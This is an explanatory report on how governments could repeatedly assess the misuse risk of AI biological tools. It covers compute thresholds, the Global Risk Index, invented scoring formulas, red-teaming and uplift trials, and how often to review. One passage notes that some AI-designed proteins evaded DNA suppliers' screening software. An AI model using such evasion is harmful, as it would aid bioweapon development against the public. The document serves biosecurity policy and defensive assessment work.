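# Recurring government risk assessment of AI biological tools: institutional design and the use of intelligence

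## AI biological tools and the case for assessing them repeatedly

An AI biological tool is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict, design or simulate biological systems. Scientists use these tools to develop drugs and vaccines, engineer enzymes and interpret genomes. Most pose little danger, but some could help a person or group with one or more steps of developing a biological weapon. So many new tools appear that any judgement about which ones are dangerous soon goes out of date. Recurring government risk assessment is a proposed response, in which a state body would assess the tools using a stable method and repeat the assessment on a schedule, continuously or whenever a specified event occurs.

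### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DNABERT identifies the parts of a stretch of DNA that are likely to control when a gene is active. ZymCTRL generates sequences for enzymes that need not exist in nature, so it is commonly called a "biological design tool". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, includes all three in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024), its survey of nearly a hundred such models. Many of these models share their basic architecture with chatbots but learn from sequences built from twenty amino acids or four DNA bases rather than from words.

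A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, including explaining biology and operating other software. It also raises a different concern from biological tools. John Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), observed that the debate over chatbots centres on whether they help novices do what experts already can. Some biological tools might instead advance the scientific frontier and make worse attacks possible.

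The two kinds overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts some large biological models as general-purpose because users can adapt them to many tasks within biology. Developers have trained some language models on protein databases as well as ordinary text.

### Agents that operate the tools

AI agents further blur the line between general-purpose models and biological tools. An agent is a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it plan, run programs and act on the results with little supervision. Using a biological tool has normally required skill in both biology and programming, because the user has to choose the tool, prepare the input, write the scripts and interpret the output. In 2024 Halstead thought general-purpose systems were too immature to do all this for a novice, though he expected they might eventually be able to.

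*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND, tested agents built on seven leading language models. Many scored at or near 80% when a question named a function, such as designing a protein, and asked which tool performs it. All seven did worse when they had to work out the right tool from a realistic research scenario. When agents operated two tools on small exercises, they often succeeded, but most could not do so every time. They frequently failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working unattended. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. Closed models often refused, or a filter stopped them.

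These were toy tasks, far simpler than producing a working design, and Lee's team asks for targeted tests of design ability before anyone draws larger conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found little research on how much easier a chat interface makes a tool to use. Uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success that comes from having a tool, has so far appeared mainly on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) compares two studies of novices. In one, novices with help from language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as a group with only the internet. In the other, a randomised trial with 153 participants, similar help did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory work.

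AI agents change what an assessor has to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that testing either one alone would not reveal. Agents could let people with less training use existing tools, and could help experts combine several tools for more ambitious work. The Forum adds that its members are not positioned to monitor the wider field of biological tools, so someone else would have to do it. A tool's risk can also rise after release without any change to the tool if a new agent becomes able to run it, and a rating made at release would not reflect that increase.

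### Why the usual filters miss them

Governments have relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify risky general-purpose models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that models grow more capable with more data, parameters and compute, so a compute threshold can trigger reporting and testing. A threshold also keeps the number of covered models small. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ operations to February 2025 and projected about thirty by the start of 2027.

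A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were primarily biological sequences. AlphaFold 2, which transformed its field, was trained with about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the lower threshold. When Epoch AI checked its collection of models in 2024, it found one primarily biological model clearly above that threshold, a Chinese protein model trained with about six times as many operations. The US government later rescinded the order (Peppin et al., 2025).

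A lower compute threshold would not have fixed the rule. Biological tools vary far more in design than language models do, so Halstead expected a looser link between compute and risk. Later data support him. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Reported training runs range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, or from about a day on a single graphics chip to a cost in the high millions of dollars. Epoch AI thinks the supply and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities open to misuse. It could estimate compute for only a small subset of the models. About one in five models were made by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a narrower task, and this can take little compute even when the resulting model is highly capable.

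The thresholds also had a loophole for large models. Epoch AI estimated that about seven billion protein sequences were known. At an average of 200 amino acids each, and counting each amino acid as one token (the unit of training data), these sequences amount to 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model could train on all of them as part of a ten-trillion-token dataset, and only about one-seventh of its training data would be biological. The biological threshold would therefore not apply, and training would use around 10²⁵ operations, too few to reach the general threshold.

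Training compute is of some use to an assessor, because protein language models have improved a good deal with scale. In 2024 their training compute appeared to be growing eight- to tenfold a year, which would soon have put more of them over a compute threshold. That growth appears to have slowed since. Epoch AI later estimated recent growth at the frontier at about 3.7-fold a year for protein language models and 2.2-fold for specialised models such as AlphaFold, with wide margins of error on both. In the same analysis, the top protein language models used about ten times as much compute as the specialised models. A threshold would therefore tend to sort tools by architecture, which is a poor indicator of danger.

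Regulators also cannot rely on a handful of companies. The Global Risk Index, a 2025 inventory, found 1,107 tools across 76 countries, and Chan and colleagues note that developers released almost as many in 2023–2024 as in the four years before. Universities build most of the publicly documented models. Development is more concentrated than the country count suggests, since Epoch AI attributes most models to the United States and China and finds companies much more prominent among the best-known ones. Even so, a few large firms can police voluntary commitments among themselves, but here the commitments would have to bind hundreds of research groups. Strict rules in one country might also send developers to another. Epoch AI has limited information about what drug and biotechnology companies build in-house, as would any review of published work.

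Open release further narrows the options. In the 2026 database, 58% of models come with public code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Fewer than 4% are available only through a developer-controlled interface. This openness comes from the norms of open science and has served biology well. But users can generally strip safeguards from a published model cheaply, as Halstead points out, and a government that learns of a problem after release has no practical way to recall the copies.

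Most AI biological tools have no safeguards to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share with safeguards at 3% of 375 tools surveyed. This widely repeated figure goes back to Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), which reported safeguards in "fewer than 3%" of a dataset of "over 360 models", or perhaps ten tools. Their definition of safeguards was broad and included filtering the training data, evaluating risk, refusing some requests and controlling access. The most capable models tended to have more protection than the rest.

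The larger Epoch AI database gives almost the same share of models with safeguards, 3.2%, but it includes leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which have them. Among the other models the share is 1.4%. The true share could be somewhat higher, because language models did most of the data extraction, and staff checked every safeguard found but did not check every paper for missed ones. The database also does not test whether any safeguard works. The percentage alone cannot measure danger, since a harmless tool may not need safeguards. Only about 3% of the models come with any documented risk assessment or risk-related test from before release. This finding is more informative for an outside assessor, who would have to start from nothing on nearly all the rest.

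### Two proposals from 2024

In 2024, two British research organisations proposed similar responses to this gap. One was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank where Nelson and Rose had already sorted biological tools by what they can do, how mature those abilities are and which uses carry high risk. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, Smith, Rose and colleagues asked the government to make such monitoring routine, through periodic, structured reviews of the scientific literature and engagement with experts across the broad range of tools. They did not think it was practical yet to evaluate the tools directly.

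They wanted the results to give ministers and officials current information, help the government decide which standards and requirements should apply to which models, and show funders which research into reducing the risk to prioritise. They held back from proposing regulation because they thought nobody yet understood the risks or the remedies well enough to define its scope. In the meantime, they recommended voluntary guidelines for developers and research into technical safeguards.

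Halstead proposed that governments list potentially dangerous capabilities, estimate how much risk each would create, and search published work for signs that released tools have them. He preferred reviewing papers to testing the tools, partly because a test might itself produce dangerous designs. He wanted the findings kept out of public view, since even a review of published papers can draw attention to dangerous ones. Governments would use the results to decide whether to follow up with more thorough assessments, research on safeguards, voluntary guidance or binding requirements. He thought developers of the riskiest tools might eventually need official approval before publishing them, and that the assessments could show whether this had become necessary.

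The two plans overlap heavily but need different kinds of ratings. Smith and colleagues hoped to match requirements to individual models, which takes ratings precise enough to distinguish one tool from another and fair enough to defend to a developer who objects. Halstead would use the ratings more like an alarm, so a government could tolerate rough ratings of individual tools as long as it noticed when the field as a whole became dangerous.

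### What the assessment would measure

Either use depends on a few terms that everyday speech runs together. A hazard is anything able to cause harm, such as a dangerous pathogen. A threat is an actor with the intent to cause harm and some ability to do it. A vulnerability is a weakness that helps an attack succeed, for example a DNA supplier that does not check its orders, and the consequence is the harm that follows. Risk combines them, in its simplest form as a product:

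risk = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

The risk of a biological attack is the chance that someone attempts one, times the chance that they succeed, times the harm if they do. A tool adds the difference between this risk with the tool and without it. Halstead notes that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI, so the risk without the tool is well above zero. Uplift raises the chance of success, and a tool that made a more harmful pathogen possible would raise the harm. Scientific papers offer evidence on both, but almost none on the chance of an attempt, which depends on who wants to carry out an attack and what means they have. The chance of an attempt also depends partly on the chance of success, since a group might try only because a tool has made success look likely.

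A government that accepted the case for recurring assessment would still have to design most of the process. It would need a method that two assessors would apply alike for turning a published benchmark score into a judgement about misuse. It would also have to decide how often to assess, since "periodic" could mean every quarter or every third year, and a capable new agent might arrive the week after a review closed. Smith and colleagues named the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) as the assessor in one line and its parent department as the lead in another. The choice of host affects what information the assessors can demand and who has to listen to them. The host would need staff who can read both machine-learning and virology papers. Intelligence agencies may know something about the chance of an attempt that journals will not publish, but outsiders cannot check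 a judgement based on secret information. Ministers who also want a thriving AI and life-sciences industry may not be the right people to direct the assessment.

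## How a literature-based risk assessment works

In a literature-based risk assessment, experts judge a tool's misuse risk from published papers and their own knowledge of the field, without running the tool. They read what its developers reported, decide whether any of it would help at some step of developing a biological weapon, and record the answer on a fixed scale so that others can repeat the assessment. The main worked example is the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which Toby Webster, Richard Moulange and colleagues produced in 2025 for RAND Europe and CLTR.

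### From 1,131 tools to 13

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes six steps: define categories of tool, search for tools, make a shortlist, survey the landscape, assess individual tools, and combine the results into a composite score.

The team defined eight categories. Four mainly cover the design of proteins, small biomolecules, genomes, and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). Two are about predicting how pathogens behave and how they interact with their hosts. The last two are immune system modelling for vaccines, and the planning, simulation and automation of experiments.

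A literature search turned up 890 tools. Experts suggested another 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131, slightly more than the 1,107 in some accounts of the Index. The team then shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, and from these chose a "minimal set" of 57 to assess in full. It chose the 57 to cover different tasks within each category, different types of model and different misuse-relevant capabilities.

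The 57 tools are not a random sample, so the share of worrying tools among them can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,131 are worrying. About 95% of the tools found have no score of their own, including 310 that the team had thought might be at the frontier. A dangerous tool could be among those 310, left out because the team had already selected a similar one.

For the landscape survey, the team looked at when and where developers released the tools, which steps of weapon development the tools might affect, and how much the landscape could change. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and most had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The team then scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on how well developed and easily available to outsiders it was.

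Based on the composite scores, the team recommended action on the 13 tools in the top band (red) and advised considering action on the 15 in the middle band (amber). The other 29 needed no immediate action. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a continuously updated successor now in development, explains that red means high concern and amber means case-by-case follow-up. Over 60% of the red tools, probably eight of the 13, are open source. One tool more or fewer would change that share by almost eight percentage points. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short hackathon paper by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), reports that protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action.

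A red rating marks a tool for closer examination and does not prove that anyone could cause harm with it. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to prioritise tools for deeper assessment, and RAND has begun to use it this way. When Lee and colleagues tested whether AI agents could choose and run biological tools, they based their questions on the tools in the Index and took both practical case studies from its high-priority group.

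### How availability moves a rating

An invented example shows how the parts of such a score interact. The scale and the formula here are made up for the purpose and are not the Index's own. Suppose assessors rate capability, maturity and availability from 1 to 5 and combine them like this:

score = capability × (maturity + availability) ÷ 2

A score of 15 or more is red, 10 to just under 15 is amber, and anything lower needs no immediate action. Suppose a university group builds a tool that predicts a biological property with some potential for misuse, and the assessors give it 4 for capability and 4 for maturity. Its rating then depends on how the group releases it.

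| Form of release | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 | Amber |
| Public website | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | Amber |
| Downloadable weights | 4 | 4 | 5 | 18 | Red |

The model is the same in all three rows. If the group publishes the weights, the tool goes from the bottom of amber to well inside red, and an assessor who has read only the original paper will not notice the change. Checking how people can get a tool is quick, so a recurring assessment could update availability far more often than capability.

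The ranking depends on the formula as well as the scores. If the assessors averaged the three numbers, the tool would get 3.0 while only vetted users had access. A polished, widely available tool that can do little harm, with 1 for capability and 5 for both maturity and availability, would get 3.7 and rank above it. Multiplying by capability prevents this, because a tool with low capability then scores low however mature and available it is (5 out of 25 in this case).

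Counting availability also means that publication raises a tool's score just as the government loses its chance to prevent copying. While the tool is open only to vetted users, officials can still talk to the developers about how to release it, but the amber rating gives them less reason to. An assessor could address this by giving each restricted tool a second score, calculated as if the developers had already released it in full.

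### Scoring the modification and the person

RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (February 2026) describes a different kind of scoring method, which covers the use of AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. It scores how severe a modification would be and how much skill a person would need to carry it out.

Scoring each modification separately for severity and required skill shows differences that a single rating for a tool would hide. One tool might help with a severe modification that only an expert team could complete, and also with a minor one that a graduate student could manage. These call for different responses, but a government that saw only the tool's overall rating would not know which modification had produced it. Separate scores also make the assessment easier to update as AI agents improve. If a new agent can run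 a tool for someone who could not do so before, the assessors can lower the skill requirement without changing the severity score.

The RAND method deals with selected viral capabilities, while the Index covers eight categories of tool. A government could first use something like the Index to find the tools that matter, then use the RAND method to work out why they matter and for whom. In the risk equation, severity relates to the harm, and skill relates to the chance of success and the number of people who could try, but neither method measures how many people want to.

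### What the tools could and could not design

A capability score depends on knowing what the tools can do. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed how well they can do three tasks: designing molecules such as proteins, modifying an existing pathogen to make it more dangerous, and designing a new virus from scratch.

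The committee found that tools could design simple molecules, including potentially harmful ones, though someone would still have to make and test them. The tools could offer some guidance for experiments to modify a pathogen but could not reliably predict the result. None could design a virus able to replicate.

A shortage of data explains much of this. Models that predict protein structure were trained on several hundred thousand structures that laboratories had measured over decades. A virus's behaviour depends on many interacting parts, on its host and on evolution, and researchers have few good measurements that link this behaviour to genetic sequences. The data are better for the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies, but scientists still had to generate many candidate designs and narrow them down through rounds of laboratory testing. The committee thought physical production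 would remain a bottleneck however good the models became.

Within the year, the committee's statement that tools could not design a self-replicating virus no longer held in general. Lee and colleagues cite work from September 2025 in which researchers used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. This does not contradict the committee's main conclusion, which was about agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, because bacteriophages infect only bacteria.

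The later evidence on simple molecules is mixed. One team showed that some AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. Other experiments suggest that tools still struggle to produce proteins that both pass these checks and work. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reported that a RAND report's lead author believed the most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

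The committee named four developments to watch for:

- models that accurately predict how a pathogen spreads and causes disease
- AI design of complete infectious agents that can replicate
- designs that need almost no laboratory testing
- better automated laboratories run by AI

A state assessor could adopt these almost unchanged and attach an if-then threshold to each, so that evidence of the capability triggers a response agreed in advance. The bacteriophage result shows that the wording would need care. That work either met the second item in 2025 or is irrelevant to it, depending on how one reads "infectious agents".

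The committee did not regard its review as a formal risk assessment, because the review left out intent. It pointed instead to a broader framework that the Academies published in 2018, which considers how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what resources and expertise an actor would need, and how well society could limit the damage. The Index's scores for maturity and availability relate mostly to the usability of the technology and the resources and expertise required. A tool's rating could therefore stay the same even if a new vaccine or better disease surveillance made the associated attack much less harmful.

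### Reading, testing and trials

Reading papers is one of four ways to learn about a tool's risk. The second is automated evaluation, in which a computer runs and scores a fixed set of tests. The third is red-teaming, in which people probe a model directly to try to get harmful results. The fourth is a controlled uplift trial, which compares people who have an AI system with people who do not, usually with participants assigned at random.

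| Method | Cost | Coverage | Danger | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature-based risk assessment | Lowest | Dozens of tools, or hundreds at less depth | May draw attention to risky tools | What developers have reported, and which tools need a closer look |
| Automated evaluation | High to build, low to repeat | Tools that do the same job | The tests may contain sensitive information | Whether a tool can do a set task |
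| Red-teaming | High each time | A few tools | Testers may produce something harmful | That a capability exists, but not that it is absent |
| Controlled uplift trial | Highest | One group of people and a few AI systems | Needs harmless stand-in tasks | Whether access improved those people's performance |

The study by Lee and colleagues shows how much work testing takes. Fifteen authors wrote 61 questions about choosing tools, asked each in two formats, and ran them three times on every model. For the practical part, they operated two tools. The Index names six authors and rates 57 tools. Author counts are a crude measure of labour, but the difference in coverage is large. Lee's team also did not check whether the proteins its agents designed would function. It scored whether the agents followed the right steps, which does not show that anyone could do harm.

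Uplift trials come closest to answering the question a government has, because they measure what people achieve. In an early one, a red-team exercise by RAND (2024), groups planned hypothetical attacks with or without a language model. The model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. RAND ran it without classified information or staff with security clearances.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues describe, in which help from language models made no significant difference to the performance of 153 novices. Because the novices were randomly assigned to get help or not, the trial is much better evidence about the effect of that help than any number of papers about what the models know.

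The trial's result is still weak evidence that the effect is zero. Suppose a trial of this size has two equal groups and half of the unaided participants succeed. AI help would have to raise the success rate to about 72% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The trial would usually miss an improvement half that large, which a government might well care about. The models tested were also more than half a year old when the results came out, and stronger ones have followed.

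Participants in both trials had language models rather than specialised biological tools. The National Academies' committee found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of biological tools, since most studies had looked at chatbots. A trial to test whether a biological tool lets experts do something new would also have to recruit experts, who are scarcer than novices and already succeed more often at ordinary tasks.

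### The case for starting with the literature

Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, made the case for a British government that was already testing general-purpose models at its AI Safety Institute. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI biological tools differ so much that the same tests will not suit them all.
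2. Officials cannot tell in advance which few tools deserve tests of their own.
3. Papers and experts provide enough information to sort tools by concern.
4. Reading costs less than testing, so it can cover more tools.
5. Tests can create dangers, so a government should run one only when it needs the answer.

They concluded that the government should begin by reviewing the literature and test a tool only when the literature doesn't settle an important decision. Red-teaming could follow for the high-risk groups of tools. Anything harmful the red team found could become an automated test for later models, and a bad result on that test could prompt further probing.

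The tools vary too much for a single test, but each category could have its own. Smith and colleagues point out that a test for tools that design proteins would be useless on tools that assemble genomes, and Lee's team had to write a separate marking scheme for each of its two case studies. Protein engineering looks like the easiest category to start with, because Epoch AI has already compiled a dataset of 361 protein-engineering models for benchmarking, as Manlangit and colleagues note.

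The difficulty of choosing which tools to test was a stronger argument for doing a literature review first in 2024 than it is now. Neither the size of the developer nor training compute is a good guide to the riskiest tools. Smith and colleagues added that nobody knew which step of weapon development was the main bottleneck, and that the answer might differ between a poorly equipped group and a well-funded one. The Index then listed 13 tools. A government starting today could begin by testing those, so the difficulty of choosing was a good reason to do one review but is a weaker reason to wait for another before any tests begin.

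The argument depends mostly on the claim that papers contain enough information to sort the tools, which is also the claim with the least evidence. Developers publish results on useful tasks, and the assessor has to infer from them how a tool would perform on a harmful one. Checking these inferences requires testing some tools after rating them and comparing the results with the ratings. The study by Lee's team measured how well agents could operate tools that the Index had rated as high priority, but it does not provide this check because it did not compare them with tools that had low ratings.

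A proper check would include tools that the assessors rated as needing no action, since any dangers they missed would be among those. It would also have to cover a fairly large number of them. If evaluators tested 29 such tools, chosen at random, and found nothing worrying, the true rate of missed dangers among tools with that rating could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten tools, it could be about 26%. A government need not do this every year, but until someone has done it once, nobody knows how reliable a no-action rating is.

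Assessing tools by reading about them takes fewer resources than testing them, but it covers far fewer tools than the headline figure of 1,131. Scoring each tool carefully takes expert time, and the Index's team did it for 57. Reading can therefore cover a few dozen tools, compared with a handful for testing. This is still a big advantage because any of several hundred research groups might produce the next important tool.

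The danger of testing can be partly avoided. Smith and colleagues worry that a test may require someone to work out how to do a step of weapon development, and so produce new information. This worry applies most to red-teaming that aims for a dangerous result. Lee's team reduced the problem by using toy tasks, one of them based on a harmless fluorescent protein, and by doing everything on computers, but its results are therefore weaker evidence about dangerous uses. Reviewing the literature also carries some danger, as Halstead pointed out, and the public version of the Index does not name the 57 tools.

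With these qualifications, the argument is sound advice about where to begin. It does not show that a government can stop there, and Smith and colleagues did not claim that it could.

### What the papers leave out

Published papers can lead assessors to overestimate the capabilities of some tools and underestimate those of others. Researchers seldom publish failures, so a tool can look more capable in a paper than it proves to be when others use it. They also seldom discuss misuse, so a capability that worries a biosecurity specialist may appear only as a minor result, or not at all. Assessors can't count on these errors cancelling out, because they affect different tools. They can correct for the first by giving a high maturity score only when an independent group has reproduced the result. Correcting for the second requires a reader who can recognize capabilities that could be misused,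 and asking the developers directly can also help.

Unpublished tools are harder to find. Experts and targeted searches supplied 241 of the Index's 1,131 tools, or 21%, which suggests how much even a good literature review misses. Most of those tools were presumably public in some form, but a company's internal model or a secret state programme might never come up. Databases also have gaps. Manlangit and colleagues found that one well-known protein-design tool was missing from the Epoch AI data they used.

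A risk assessment based on published papers can miss unpublished tools. Such tools would score low on availability anyway because they have few users, and that is reasonable when the developer is a company with no wish to harm anyone. But if the developer is a hostile state, those few users may be exactly the people a government is worried about. Reading papers more thoroughly won't solve this problem, so it is one of the main reasons to consider using intelligence.

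The Index assesses tools one at a time, but a capable user may combine several. Zakaria acknowledges that rigid categories miss risks at the boundaries between them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experimental planning, especially when agents operate them, and giving less attention to those that only classify or check data. An assessor who did this could score the most likely combinations separately. Scoring every combination would be impractical, because 57 tools make 1,596 pairs.

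A single score can also hide disagreement. Take the invented tool again, with its weights available for download, and suppose one expert rates its capability 2 and another rates it 5. The average, 3.5, gives a score of 15.75, which is red. The first expert's rating alone would have given 9, below the amber band, and the second's would have given 22.5. A minister who is told only that the tool is red will not learn that one of the two experts saw no need for action.

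Assessors can fix this fault in how they report scores by publishing the range and the reasons for it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes a more explicit approach. It breaks the risk into six quantities, from the number of people with the resources and intent for an attack to the number who might die. It estimates them from case studies, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. When experts estimate each quantity, readers can see where the experts disagree and whether the disagreement affects the result. The estimates may still look more reliable than they are, especially for events with few precedents.

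The choice of experts also matters. Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, demonstrated a repeatable way to collect expert judgements on how maturing technologies affect the development of harmful biological agents. They recommended applying it with a broader variety of experts. Experts with the same training may agree closely and all be wrong, and a published range of their estimates would not reveal the error.

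The most basic objection is that the literature may be too weak to support any rating. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on two ways AI might increase biological risk: language models could supply information and plans, and biological tools could help create something new. They found the studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency. Based on the available evidence, neither kind of system posed an immediate risk.

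The bacteriophage genomes, the tests of agents and the laboratory trial have since added to the evidence. Their results are mixed, and none shows a person using a biological tool to get closer to a weapon. The complaint about method therefore still has merit, and it applies to the Index too, because careful scoring cannot make up for studies that nobody has done. Peppin and colleagues wanted better accounts of how harm would come about and more rigorous tests of those accounts. A literature review can help improve the accounts by showing which steps the tools might affect, but testing them requires experiments.

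The evidence needed for a red rating depends on what the government does with it. Ratings from the literature are strong enough to justify a few weeks of testing. The evidence may be speculative, but a mistake wastes only some money and expert time. Before limiting publication, a government would need to test the tool directly, because a mistake would hold back useful research and the developer could fairly ask for better evidence than a score based on papers.

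## How often to assess, and what should trigger an early review

A literature review covers only the tools that existed at the time of the search, so a government has to repeat it to keep its assessment current. The government can do this on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, or monitor continuously, finding and rating tools as developers release them. Or it can begin an early review whenever a specified event occurs, such as the release of an important new dataset.

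A fixed schedule helps assessors detect slow change. They ask the same questions in every round, so they can spot trends nobody set out to watch for. They also reassess old tools whose risk may have changed since release. But a tool released the week after a round closes will go unrated until the next one.

Continuous monitoring shortens that wait to days or weeks. But people who look at one release at a time may judge each to be a small step and overlook how far the field has moved. They can also miss releases, depending on which sources they check. Manlangit and colleagues found three later versions of one protein-design tool in a specialised database, while a general database of AI models listed only the original.

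Event-triggered reviews put effort where risk has probably changed, but they work only for changes that someone foresaw. A government that relied on them would also need some monitoring to notice the triggering events. Training compute would be an easy trigger to define, but Halstead doubted that it is a good guide to the risk of biological tools. The National Academies committee wanted both continual assessment and periodic reassessment, which leaves open how often to reassess.

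### How quickly a snapshot ages

The Global Risk Index gives a rough basis for choosing an interval. Most of the 57 tools its team scored had appeared in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria. Suppose that half of the leading tools at any time are less than 18 months old, that their ages follow an exponential distribution, and that the number of leading tools stays the same. An assessment that is t months old lacks every tool younger than t months, so:

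share of leading tools missing = 1 − 2^(−t/18)

For a leading group of 57 tools, this gives:

| Age of assessment | Share missing | Tools missing | Of these, likely red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 6 | 1 |
| 6 months | 21% | 12 | 3 |
| 12 months | 37% | 21 | 5 |
| 24 months | 60% | 34 | 8 |

The last column assumes that new tools would earn red ratings as often as those in the Index, where 13 of the 57 did.

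An assessment starts to go out of date when the assessors stop searching, which may be long before they publish. If writing and review take six months, the assessment already lacks a fifth of the leading tools on publication day. If a government published once a year with that delay, its latest search would be 18 months old just before each new edition, and half the leading tools would be missing. Readers also keep using old figures. Chan and colleagues took their count of tools from the Index in September 2026, when it was at least eight months old and, by this formula, lacked more than a quarter of the leading tools.

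The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The Index's 57 tools were chosen for variety, and if that selection favoured recent ones, leading tools in general are older and a snapshot goes out of date more slowly. But "most" means only that the median age was below 18 months. If the median was 12 months, half the leading tools would be missing from a snapshot after a year.

An exponential distribution also implies that a leading tool is equally likely to lose its place next month whether it is new or three years old. Real turnover is probably less even, because one new dataset or technique can lead to several new tools within a few months.

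The number of tools is also growing. Developers released almost as many in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years, which implies growth of roughly a quarter a year if growth was smooth. Growth at a constant rate would raise the number of tools missing from an assessment but not the share, because the mix of old and new tools would stay the same. If the leading group grew from 57 at that rate, an assessment would lack about 26 tools after a year instead of 21. Accelerating growth would raise the share as well.

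The formula counts only missing tools, not outdated ratings. A tool that has fallen behind the leaders is no safer than before, so assessors should keep its rating.

A government willing to miss about a fifth of the leading tools would need to update its assessment every six months. Each update could cover only the 12 or so tools that had newly joined the leading group, rather than rescoring all 57. Staff could also check monthly whether restricted tools had become public, but those checks could not replace a capability review, because the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was.

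### Automating the search

RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static" and is building its Risk Index Observatory to provide continuous ones. In the design, software searches the web and detects new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the subject then does a first screening of their technical descriptions, and experts assess the capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse of the tools that seem most important. RAND plans to turn the results into dashboards and early warnings, and to share the details only with trusted governments.

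The Observatory is still in development, and RAND intends to add the automated search "eventually". For now, the argument for it is based on its design.

The number of new tools makes some kind of triage necessary. Epoch AI's 2026 database listed 1,196 models released since September 2024, or roughly 60 a month. The Index scored 57 in total, so scoring every new model with equal care would take about as much work each month as the entire Index did.

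To illustrate triage with invented rates, suppose 720 new tools appear in a year and 1% of them, about seven, deserve a red rating. The language model correctly flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Experts would then have about 78 tools to review, of which only six or seven would be red. That is more tools than the Index covered, but a permanent team could review them. The model would also miss a red tool every year or two, unnoticed. The experts could estimate how often this happened by reviewing a random sample of the tools the model had not flagged.

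Like a human reader, the language model could also miss a worrying capability that the developers had left out of their description.

The Observatory's other project is a calculator for developers. A developer enters a model's characteristics and the planned form of release, and the calculator returns a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. This could help at a stage that outside monitoring usually misses, because a developer could compare a restricted release with an open one before choosing.

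The result depends on what the developer enters, though, so a developer who wanted a low score could adjust the answers until the calculator gave one. RAND says the calculator will not be a safety certificate. A government could ask developers to submit their entries with the result so that its own assessors could check them.

### What changed between two horizon scans

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, publishes an *AIxBio Horizon Scan* every six months. A horizon scan is a structured review of recent developments, here in AI and the life sciences, and of what experts expect next. For each scan, the author combines published work with the views of about 10 to 20 experts, and a working group reviews the draft. NTI invites earlier participants back each time for continuity.

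The first edition, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026), drew on 21 experts consulted in late 2025, who expected AI agents to become much better at working with biological tools within 6 to 18 months. As an example of how quickly a restricted capability can spread, it cites an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 that came out six months after the original, with comparable capabilities and a quarter of the training compute.

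Interviews for the spring edition, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), ended at the start of April. Overall, the experts saw refinement but no fundamental shift. Protein-design tools had continued to improve, and one new version was about ten times faster than its predecessor. Coding agents had made the software behind biological tools easier to use. More of the important data and models were in private hands, which may prevent some misuse but also makes the models harder for outsiders to assess. Some experts had noticed a pause in connecting language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

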